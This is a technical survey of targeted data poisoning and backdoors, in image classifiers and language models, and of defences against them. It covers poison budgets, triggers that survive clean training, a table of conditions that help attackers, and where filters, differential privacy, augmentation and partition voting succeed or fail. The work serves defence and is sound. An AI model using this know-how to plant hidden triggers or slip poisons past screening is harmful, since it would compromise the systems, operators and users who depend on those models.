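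The number of poisons needed also varies widely with the task and the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a steep threshold for a small add-on to a language model: 15 poisons had a detectable effect, 19 worked about half the time and 23 worked more than 90% of the time. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisons succeeded, even when poisons made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000, more than ten times the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. There too, the number of poisons predicted success better than their share of the data.

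Later training can also weaken a trigger. Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document attack straight after the initial training, before the further training that turns a model into a product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that makes a model issue a harmful command, then put the model through several stages of clean training. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries worked. With 500,000 poisoned documents, it worked on 10.5% of prompts when it was a rare string of characters and 92.7% when it was an ordinary-looking file path. So 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished product, but clean training doesn't reliably remove a trigger planted with many more.

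### When more clean data helps

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example carries information about just one feature, and the training method limits how much any one example can change the result. The key quantity is the number of clean examples per feature.

Suppose a scanner decides whether to refuse bags with one kind of hidden compartment by averaging the training examples that show it. Each honest example counts as +1, towards refusal, and each poisoned example counts as −5, the most that the cap allows. With three honest examples and one poisoned example, the average is −0.5 and the scanner allows the bag. If there are 100 honest examples instead, the average is 0.94 and the scanner refuses the bag, so the attacker would need 21 poisoned examples to get it allowed. Adding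 a million training examples without the compartment wouldn't change either result.

In the theory, s is the share of examples that are poisoned and τ is the cap. If each feature has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can outweigh them. Each poisoned feature then has a squared error of about τ², and the share of features affected is proportional to s, so the total damage is about sτ². If each feature has many clean examples, every feature gets some poisoned examples but moves by only about sτ, so the damage is about (sτ)².

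The best cap is a compromise, because a low one also discards information from unusual clean examples. With the best cap, the damage grows with the poisoned share s as s^(q/(q+2)) when clean examples are scarce and as s^(2−2/q) when they are plentiful. A larger q means that extreme clean examples are rarer. If q is 2, these rates are √s and s, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth when clean examples are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful.

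This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters most when the additional clean data contain no information about the feature under attack, and that their share of the training set matters most when the clean data do. That would explain both the language-model triggers and the dilution of feature collision. But it is an inference from the theory, which predicts how much worse a model gets on clean data overall, not whether a chosen input gets through. Halder and colleagues treat the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

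*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a different simplified model, in which the attacker adds a trigger to some examples and gives them false labels. As the poisoned share s falls, the trigger has to be stronger, meaning that it changes the input more. The strength needed grows as s^(−1/2) if the features are frozen, but only as s^(−1/4) if training can adapt them. If the poisoned share is 100 times smaller, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong with frozen features and about 3 times as strong with adaptable ones. In experiments on three image datasets, a weaker trigger was also enough when the network learned its features.

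So although training from scratch defeated nearly all the feature-collision attacks in the benchmark, it may make a planted trigger easier to learn. But the theory doesn't fully explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as clean data grows. Under the theory, if clean data grew a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the attacker would still need a trigger about three times as strong.

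### Estimating exposure for a particular classifier

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a rough limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. If a training method needs at least n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, the limit is about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that, above this limit, a random sample large enough to learn from would usually contain a poisoned example.

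To apply the rule, the luggage operator could train the scanner on random subsets of different sizes. If the scanner needs 2,000 images before it reliably refuses a certain kind of bag, the limit for a training set of 100,000 is around 50 poisoned images. The limit is lower for kinds of bag that are harder to learn.

Wang and colleagues proved the rule only for some simple cases, and it leaves out a constant factor that could be large. It also assumes an attacker who can add or remove any examples and choose their labels. So the estimate of 50 is unreliable. Ordinary training might fail with fewer poisoned examples, and a clean-label attacker might need many more.

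The operator can also look for the most exposed targets without running any attack. Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data from 100 random starts and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly, checking after each of 40 passes through the data. The final network's confidence is a poor substitute for this score. In one test, two groups of aeroplane images both had average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher score and 91% of the time on the group with the lower score.

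The score mattered more as the budget shrank. These are the results for gradient matching against pictures of dogs, with 50,000 training images:

| Poisons | Success on the highest-scoring targets | Success on the lowest-scoring targets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96% | 99% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 74% | 96% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 59% | 95% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26% | 66% |

An operator who tested only with 500 poisons would conclude that all the dog images were equally vulnerable. However, the score is better at identifying extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14. It also failed on TinyImageNet, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having too few training images per category.

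The most direct check is to attack a copy of the classifier, using the threat model's budget and many different prohibited targets. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate against such targets could still be as high as 3%, and a better attack might succeed more often.

The supplier's employee can alter up to 20,000 luggage-scanner images, which is more than enough, so success depends more on whether the operator freezes the early layers and whether the employee's pictures of the bag match the checkpoint scan. The 50–90 range for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a misleading guide to whether the traveller's 50 safe bags would be enough, because the traveller can neither write the labels nor adjust pixels. A distinctive object in correctly labelled bags is more like Turner and colleagues' trigger, which succeeded 1% of the time with 500 specially altered images in the benchmark's test of training from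 scratch. The traveller would probably fail with bags that look obviously safe.

The operator can check each attacker against the conditions below. Several of them matter only for some attacks.

| Condition that helps the attacker | Evidence | What its absence does |
|---|---|---|
| The operator freezes the early layers | Schwarzschild and colleagues: Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on a known frozen network | Training from scratch cut this to 2.3%, but gradient matching still reached 26% |
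| The attacker knows the network | Schwarzschild and colleagues: feature collision succeeded 22% of the time | Success fell to 7%, though practising on several designs can recover much of the loss |
| The attacker has the exact target image | Schwarzschild and colleagues: feature collision 92%, convex polytope 88% | Mirroring the target left 7% and 40% |
| Nobody limits or notices changes to the images | Schwarzschild and colleagues: feature collision 92% | A limit of 8 levels left 7%, but convex polytope still reached 80% |
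| The operator doesn't use augmentation, or the attacker allows for it | Schwarzschild and colleagues: feature collision 92% without it | Success fell to 42–51%; gradient matching recovers if the attacker plans for it |
| The optimiser and learning rate suit the attack | Schwarzschild and colleagues on optimisers; Souly and colleagues on learning rates | SGD hindered convex polytope but not feature collision; a lower learning rate raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90 |
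| The wrong class is an easy one for that target | Xu and colleagues: 93% for ships with the easiest class | 67% with the hardest class |
| Clean networks classify the target inconsistently | Xu and colleagues: 50 poisons succeeded 66% of the time | 26% for the most consistently classified targets |
| Few clean examples bear on the attacked feature | Souly and colleagues: 50–90 poisons were enough at every size of training set | Relevant clean data can dilute the poison: 250 feature-collision poisons fell from 93% to 14% |
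| No clean training follows the poisoning | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents worked straight after initial training | Hu and colleagues: 2,500 documents left 1.4%, but much larger doses survived |

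## Screening training data before it is used

An operator who knows which attackers could succeed can try to remove their poisoned examples before training. Every screening method relies on an assumption about those examples and fails when the assumption is wrong. The table lists the methods in the order a team would probably try them.

| Method | What the operator does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
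| Records and source limits | Traces each example to its source and caps how many one source can supply | The records are accurate and one attacker can't pose as many sources |
| Human review | Has people check the examples and their labels | The alteration is visible or the label is wrong |
| Outlier tests | Discards examples unlike the rest of their class | Poisons stand apart from the clean examples |
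| Neighbour agreement | Discards examples whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label | Poisons lie among examples of the target's true class and don't outnumber them |
| Comparison with verified examples | Discards examples that resemble known poisons more than known clean data | The verification is correct and the poisons resemble one another |
| Rewriting (text only) | Has a language model reword each example | Rewording breaks the poison but keeps what the classifier needs to learn |

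### Records and source limits

Because neither people nor outlier tests reliably find clean-label poisons, Geiping and colleagues conclude that the best protection is to secure the whole data pipeline. Hashes and signatures are part of this because they reveal files that someone has changed. Limiting how much data each source can contribute helps even when nobody notices the change, because it reduces the share of the training data an attacker can poison.

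The limit has to reduce the attacker's share of the data. Discarding training images at random leaves that share about the same. When Geiping and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, their attack still worked in all five runs after they discarded half the data, and in three of five after they discarded 70%.

A limit may have to be very low to be useful. Even if the luggage operator accepted only 100 images from its supplier, the employee could alter up to 0.1% of the training set, and gradient matching often succeeded at that level in Xu and colleagues' tests. That limit would also exclude nearly all the images the operator had wanted to buy.

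Limits are more practical against the frequent traveller. The operator could keep only a few scans per traveller, but it would have to record whose bag each scan shows, and the traveller could get around the limit by asking friends to carry similar bags. A web firewall can similarly give less weight to traffic that its operator has little reason to trust.

### Human review

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on human review. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisons from a different attack. Three annotators checked each set, viewing every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

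People inspecting the images caught about 92% of those with flipped labels and 89% of those with both a false label and an altered picture. Five of the 16 attacks altered the picture but left the label unchanged, and the 15 people who inspected those sets missed over 86% of the poisoned images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%.

Annotators across the whole study also flagged 9% of the clean images. At these rates, someone reviewing 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would flag about 82 clean images and at most 14 poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square, so people might do better with larger ones, which Zeng and colleagues didn't test. Reviewing labels is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to use clean-label poisons, which are harder to make.

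### Outlier tests

A network may represent poisons differently from clean examples even when people can't see the difference. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in feature space along which the examples of a class vary most. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute every example's features and subtract the class average.
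3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score (its centred features · v)².
5. Discard the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the most poisons the operator expects, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose the "allow" class has five clean bags, at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and one poison at (6, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the bags vary most along the first feature. The poison scores 25, the clean bag at (−1, 0) scores 4, and the others score 1 or less. An operator who expects one poison discards 1.5 times that number, rounded up to two, which removes the poison and the clean bag at (−1, 0).

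If the poison is at (0.5, 0) instead, it scores 0.17. The clean bags at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have the two highest scores, 1.17 and 0.84, so the operator discards them and trains on the poison.

Tran and colleagues proved that the test separates poisoned examples from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/s, where s is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The averages must therefore be about 8σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is. The test can work at smaller distances, but the guarantee is weakest when the poisoned share is small.

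*Activation clustering* also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress the last hidden layer's output to a few numbers per example and use them to split each class into two groups. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while in poisoned classes more than 99% of the poisons ended up in a separate group. The operator can treat an unusually small group as suspect. This assumes that poisons are a minority of the class and that no clean subgroup is equally small. For example, scans of bags containing musical instruments might form a small group even though the bags are safe.

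Both methods did well in their original tests, but those tests used triggers on falsely labelled images. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit differs from real speed limit signs in much more than its trigger. Correctly labelled poisons lack most of that difference, and spectral signatures missed nearly all of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger poisons. Zeng and colleagues used a spectral score to choose the least suspicious images from a class in which 10% were feature-collision poisons. Of the chosen images, 87% were clean, slightly worse than the 90% expected from choosing at random.

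Han and colleagues tested activation clustering against four clean-label trigger attacks. It cut the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, though the network's accuracy fell by five percentage points. It had almost no effect on the other three, in which the attacker chooses which images to poison instead of picking them at random. Those attacks still succeeded 89–94% of the time.

Gradient matching is even harder to filter, because it doesn't try to move the poisons' features anywhere in particular. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in one class, then discarded the 500 that an outlier test ranked most suspicious. On average, 248 of these were poisons, compared with 200 for random choice. Discarding 1,000 images removed 467 poisons, compared with 400 for random choice. That left more than 1,500 poisons, three times as many as the attack needed for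 a 90% success rate in their other tests.

That experiment was an unusually hard test for the filter because poisons made up 40% of the class and so influenced what the filter treated as normal. De Gaspari and colleagues similarly say that filters using only the last layer's features work only when there are few poisons. Their alternative summarises an example's features at many layers and discards the example if the summary is closer to the average for another class. They designed it for transfer learning, so it doesn't show whether a filter can protect a network trained from scratch.

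### Neighbour agreement

A feature-collision poison has to be close to its target, which puts a "safe" bag among prohibited ones in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to find it. For each training example, the deep k-NN filter:

1. computes its features in the network's last layer before the decision;
2. finds the k examples with the closest features;
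3. finds the most common label among those neighbours;
4. discards the example if its own label is different.

Suppose four prohibited bags and two poisons lie close together, far from everything else, and k is 5. Each poison's neighbours are the other poison and the four prohibited bags, so the vote is 4–1 for "refuse" and the filter discards the poison. Each prohibited bag's neighbours are the other three prohibited bags and the two poisons, so the vote is 3–2 for "refuse" and the filter keeps the bag. If k were 1 and the poisons were each other's nearest neighbours, the filter would keep both poisons.

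Now suppose there are four poisons and only two prohibited bags. Each poison's neighbours are the other three poisons and the two prohibited bags, so the filter keeps all four. Each prohibited bag's neighbours are the four poisons and the other prohibited bag, so the filter discards both, removing the only examples that could have counteracted the attack.

Poisons can't make up a majority of an example's k nearest neighbors if k is more than twice their number. Since the operator doesn't know that number, Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests the filter found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons while discarding 0.6% of the clean images. It also found all 510 convex polytope poisons, discarding 4.3% of the clean images, and every attack failed.

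Those tests used ten classes of equal size, whereas a permission classifier usually has two, and prohibited examples are rare. With 99,000 permitted images and 1,000 prohibited ones, the recommended k would make most of each prohibited image's neighbors permitted images, so the filter would discard the entire prohibited class. Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating examples in the smaller classes until all classes are the same size. But with two equal classes, a k of twice the class size includes the whole training set, so k has to stay well below that.

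Copying doesn't help if the training set has no examples like the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the filter becomes less effective when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because the poisons no longer sit inside an established cluster. For the scanner, such a target could be a new kind of prohibited item. They also found that poisons usually passed the filter when they outnumbered the examples of the target's true class. To stop the attack completely in their experiment, they had to discard over 70 of roughly 500 training images, including 45 clean ones.

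### Comparing with verified examples

Some filters compare the suspect data with a small set that the operator trusts. Zeng and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images with a standard trigger when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but only 3% when one of those 100 was poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues tested five such defences, of which only the frequency detector filters training data. It failed when 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, as did a test for compromised models. A method for removing triggers from a trained model failed at 0.8%, with attacks succeeding 82% of the time instead of 13%. The researchers report results for the other two only at 3% and 20%. Their conclusion that such defences fail when under 1% of the trusted set is poisoned slightly overstates the evidence, since they showed this for only one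 of the five. Still, a trusted set chosen by ordinary human review could easily contain 1% clean-label poisons.

SAGE, the defence by Han and colleagues, uses verified poisons as well as verified clean examples. It first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 categories, to give images of the same category similar features. It then compares each suspect image with the verified ones and estimates the probability that it is a poison:

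p = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · simⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · simⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified example j is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and simⱼ is the cosine similarity between its features and the suspect image's. The number τ, which SAGE learns in training, sets how much more the closest examples count. The operator discards the image if p is at least 0.5.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set had only 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. Suppose τ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts e^(13 × 0.3), or about 49, times as much as a clean image, so p is 98/118, about 0.83, and the operator discards the image. If the image's similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, p would be 0.27 and the operator would keep it.

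In the next table, 500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Counts are averages over 20 poisoned datasets.

| | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no filter | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| SAGE: poisons found | 497 | 496 | 480 |
| SAGE: images discarded | 769 | 832 | 897 |
| SAGE: attack success | 0% | 0% | 5% |
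| Deep k-NN: poisons found | 85 | 176 | 39 |
| Deep k-NN: images discarded | 273 | 363 | 225 |
| Deep k-NN: attack success | 10% | 0% | 10% |

At each perturbation bound tested (8, 16 and 22), SAGE found at least 480 poisons on average, kept attack success to 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the data. But each setting had only 20 trials, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

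The success rates for gradient matching may be misleading. Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, which is far more than removing 225 of 50,000 images should cause. The networks trained with and without a filter may therefore have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack. The number of poisons found is better evidence, and SAGE found far more than the other filters. EPIC, another filter in the comparison, also held gradient matching to 5%, but only 60 of the roughly 20,000 images it discarded were poisons, while discarding that many at random would have removed about 200.

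SAGE is cheap to run. Training its network took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and checking 50,000 images took four.

Finding the first two poisons is the difficult part. Without any, every gⱼ is 0 and SAGE discards nothing. Han and colleagues took theirs from the attack they were defending against, and from the class it had altered. They suggest that a forensic expert could identify some, but they didn't test this. If 1% of the images were poisoned, even an expert who made no mistakes would have to inspect about 200 randomly chosen images to find two poisons. If the traveller's 50 scans were the only poisons among the scanner's 100,000 images, the expert would have to inspect about 4,000. SAGE is therefore more useful after an investigation has found some poisons than for a first check.

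A mistake in verification could also let poison through. If the expert in the example above had marked one of the two poisons as clean, p would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.42 and the suspect image would have stayed. Han and colleagues didn't measure the effect of such mistakes, but they found that the clean images need to cover every class evenly. When they chose them at random, SAGE discarded 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

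SAGE did less well on harder tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisons and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, a difference of only four trials out of 20. It cut the success rates of the four trigger attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. One rival filter did better against all four, but the resulting networks were only 46–55% accurate.

Han and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about SAGE. Such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, or run two attacks so that finding poisons from one would reveal little about the other. SAGE may transfer poorly to a luggage scanner, because its features come from everyday photographs, which look very different from X-ray images. Like the other filters here, SAGE has no certificate, which is a proof that a limited number of poisons can't change a decision.

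### Rewriting suspect text

Another option for text is to reword every example and train on the new version. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on data designed to teach language models to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. For each training example, the method finds three similar harmless texts and gives them to a second language model, which rewrites the example without its malicious content.

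Averaged over five attacks and four small models, this cut attack success from 74.6% to 30.7%. The best of the other kinds of defence they tried, which filters the model's output as it is generated, only reduced it to 49.0%. Leaving out the harmless texts raised attack success from 30.7% to 40.2%. Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that including these texts makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes as given that the texts push the rewriting model towards harmless output.

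Rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes without rewriting. Rewriting 800 examples took 1.1 minutes, so at the same speed a million would take nearly a day on one graphics card. In a separate test on ordinary training data, rewriting didn't lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

They also tried poisons without triggers, making 2% of 5,000 examples openly harmful. The trained models complied with 57–76% of harmful requests, up from 2–27% before the attack. Rewriting lowered this to 26–35%, undoing much but not all of the damage.

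These poisons were easy to recognise because half the examples in the trigger tests were poisoned and the rewriting model was told that an attacker had added harmful content. A clean-label poison for a prompt filter would be a harmless request, correctly labelled "allow", with nothing malicious to remove. Rewriting might still break its trigger. Asking the model to paraphrase each example, with no mention of safety, cut average attack success to 41.0%, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the change of wording. An attacker could respond with a trigger that survives rewording, such as an unusual topic, but Halloran and Bhatt didn't test attackers who adapt.

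The operator of a prompt filter also can't use this method on the whole training set, because the filter learns what to refuse from harmful requests. Rewriting those would produce harmless requests labelled "refuse", which would teach the filter to block legitimate users. The operator would have to rewrite only the permitted examples. But the classifier might then learn to treat the rewriting model's style as a sign that a request is safe, and an attacker could get a prohibited request through by imitating that style.

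## Training so that a few examples cannot change a decision

Even SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues, missed some poisons. An operator can therefore train the classifier so that a few leftover poisons have too little influence to change a decision. Some training methods only make attacks fail more often, while others provide a certificate for each decision.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

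Differential privacy is a standard for training a model without revealing who is in the data. It requires that replacing any one example hardly changes what training is likely to produce, which is also what a defender against poisoning wants. The usual way to meet it is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the parameters.

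The poisoned safe bag in the gradient-matching example had the gradient (4, 3), which has length 5. Clipping with C = 1 shortens it to (0.8, 0.6). The clipped gradient still points in the direction the attacker wants, but it's a fifth as long, and the noise may mask it. Clipping alone probably wouldn't stop hundreds of poisons, because their shortened gradients still point in similar directions and add up. The noise also masks unusual clean examples, which lowers accuracy.

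Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the formal requirement:

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

Here M(A) is what training produces from dataset A, B is any dataset that differs from A in one example, and S is any set of possible results. The number λ (more often written ε, which is also the symbol for the perturbation bound) limits the influence of one example, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

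Let S be the set of all scanners that would allow the attacker's bag. Suppose clean training produces one of these 1% of the time, δ is 0 and λ is 0.1. The rule, applied once per poison, shows that ten poisons can raise the 1% to at most 1% × e^(10 × 0.1), or 2.7%. With 50 poisons the limit is 148%, which guarantees nothing. If λ is 1, the limit reaches 148% with only five poisons.

In practice, private training has greatly reduced accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested it against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of ε = 16, getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reported a better result with the same share of poisoned images and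 the same bound. At one noise level, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 1% and accuracy fell by about ten points. But an attacker who designed the poisons with private training in mind still succeeded 40% of the time. The two results may differ because the attacks accounted for the defence to different degrees.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) later tested defenses on photographs of physical objects seen under varying conditions, which is closer to the luggage problem. In its tests, private training again stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy. EPIC, which discards suspect examples during training, reduced accuracy less but left 20% of the target object's images affected. Compressing every training image as a JPEG also disabled the poisons, as did storing each pixel with fewer brightness levels, which reduced accuracy less.

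### Mixing up the training images

Random crops and flips stop gradient matching only until the attacker allows for them. Borgnia and colleagues tried stronger kinds of augmentation:

- *Mixup* averages two or more training images, and averages their labels in the same proportions.
- *Cutout* blanks out a random rectangle.
- *CutMix* fills the rectangle with a piece of another image and mixes the labels according to area.
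- *MaxUp* makes several altered versions of each image and trains on whichever one the network finds hardest.

They tested each method against gradient matching, training a new network in each of 20 runs.

| Training method | Success of the ordinary attack | Success when designed for the defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Private training, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
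| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

MaxUp defended better than private training against an informed attacker and reduced accuracy less. It still lowered accuracy by six points, although the paper's title claims no accuracy tradeoff. The methods that barely reduced accuracy let an informed attacker succeed most of the time. The 20% attack success rate comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

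Augmentation did better against visible triggers. Borgnia and colleagues stamped a small patch on every training image in one class, leaving the labels correct. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%. Accuracy rose from 85% to 94% because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. Mixup made no difference, probably because the patch is still there after the images are averaged. In a similar test, *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%.

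CutMix could give a luggage scanner wrong training labels, though. If the pasted rectangle covers a quarter of the image of a safe bag and contains a whole knife, CutMix would label the result 75% "allow", even though the scanner should refuse any bag with a knife in it. The operator could mix only images with the same label, but that might weaken the defence.

### Practising against poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, went further and had the defender make poisons during training. For each batch, their method:

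1. puts about three quarters of the images in a group of stand-in poisons and treats the rest as stand-in targets;
2. gives the targets a wrong label, the one most common among the stand-in poisons;
3. runs five steps of gradient matching on the stand-in poisons, keeping every change within ε, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label;
4. trains on the altered poisons and the untouched targets, all with their correct labels.

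The network repeatedly learns to classify targets correctly while other images in the batch push it to misclassify them. When the researchers plotted the feature space after training, real poisons that ended up near a target were classified like the target, as if the poisons had been mislabeled.

The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, even though the attacker had prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, a much smaller drop than with private training, but training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

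Training against gradient-matching poisons also helped against other attacks. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%, and Bullseye Polytope's fell from 80% to 8% when the operator retrained every layer of an existing network. When the operator retrained only the last layer, filters worked better. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both stopped Bullseye Polytope completely and kept the classifier's accuracy above 91%, while training against poisons left the attack with a 10% success rate and the classifier with 88.6% accuracy. But the researchers had given the filters the exact number of poisons, which an operator wouldn't know.

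Against visible triggers, the simplest version of the defence worked best. Pasting random pieces of other training images into the images in each batch, much as CutMix does, cut the attack's success rate from 70–80% to about 26% with no extra training time. Computing the most harmful patch to train against took six hours and barely helped.

None of this comes with a proof. The operator also has to choose ε in advance, and a real attacker may exceed it.

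### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to get a proof for deep networks by limiting how many models each training example can reach. The operator:

1. computes a number from each training example (a hash) and uses it to assign the example to one of k parts;
2. trains one model on each part, separately from the others;
3. has every model classify each new input, and takes the most common answer.

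For images, the hash can be the sum of the pixel values. If there are 250 parts and the sum is 1,000,003, dividing by 250 leaves a remainder of 3, so the image goes into part 3. Because the hash depends only on the example, adding a poisoned example never moves any other example to a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so the operator sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random starting values.

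Inserting one poisoned example therefore changes one part of the training data, the one model trained on that part, and at most one vote. The proof holds even if that example lets the attacker choose the model's vote.

Suppose 250 models classify a prohibited bag, 160 vote "refuse" and 90 vote "allow", and ties count as "refuse". Each inserted poison can switch one vote. After 35 insertions the vote is at worst 125 to 125, so the scanner still refuses the bag. A 36th could change the decision to "allow". Editing an existing image can switch two votes, because changing its pixels may change its hash and move it to a different part of the training set. One model then loses an example and another gains a poison, so the guarantee covers only 17 edits.

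Levine and Feizi take the most common answer, but their counting argument also works if the operator sets a stricter rule. If the scanner allowed a bag only when at least 200 models voted "allow", the attacker would have to switch 110 votes. By this arithmetic, which isn't in their paper, 109 insertions or 54 edits could not get the bag through. However, the scanner would also refuse every safe bag with fewer than 200 "allow" votes. An attacker could also block safe bags more easily, since six poisoned examples might be enough to stop one that had 205.

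Accuracy is the larger problem, because each model is trained on little data. The last column of the next table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
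| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so splitting the training set lowers accuracy only a little. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers nine inserted images or four edited ones, while the gradient-matching tests usually edited 500. Splitting the data into more parts can weaken the guarantee, because poorly trained models give conflicting predictions.

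A variant of the method splits only the labels and trains every model on all the images. With 250 parts, it withstands 124 label changes on CIFAR-10, at 90% accuracy. But it assumes that the attacker can change only labels, so it doesn't cover clean-label poisons.

### Choosing the parts

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) estimates how many parts an operator can use by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one model needs. If the luggage scanner needs 2,000 images to recognise a certain kind of prohibited bag, as supposed earlier, then 100,000 images are enough for about 50 models, not 250. Even if all 50 voted to refuse a bag, a majority vote could guarantee that decision against only 25 insertions or 12 edits. At worst, the traveller's 50 safe bags could each land in a different part and so affect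 every model.

A hash would also scatter the supplier's 20,000 images across all the parts, so the employee could influence every model. The operator could instead keep the supplier's images together in ten of the 50 parts. The employee would then control at most ten of the 50 votes, however many images they altered, and a bag that 40 models refused would stay refused. Those ten models might be weaker because they would learn only from the supplier's images. Wang and Feizi describe an existing method, Temporal Aggregation, that similarly splits data by date and protects against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough.

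Other successors change how the parts overlap or how the models vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses training sets that overlap in a fixed pattern, which gives stronger guarantees than separate parts. Run-off Election holds a second vote between the two leading answers. The second vote can't help a classifier whose only answers are "allow" and "refuse", because it would be the same as the first.

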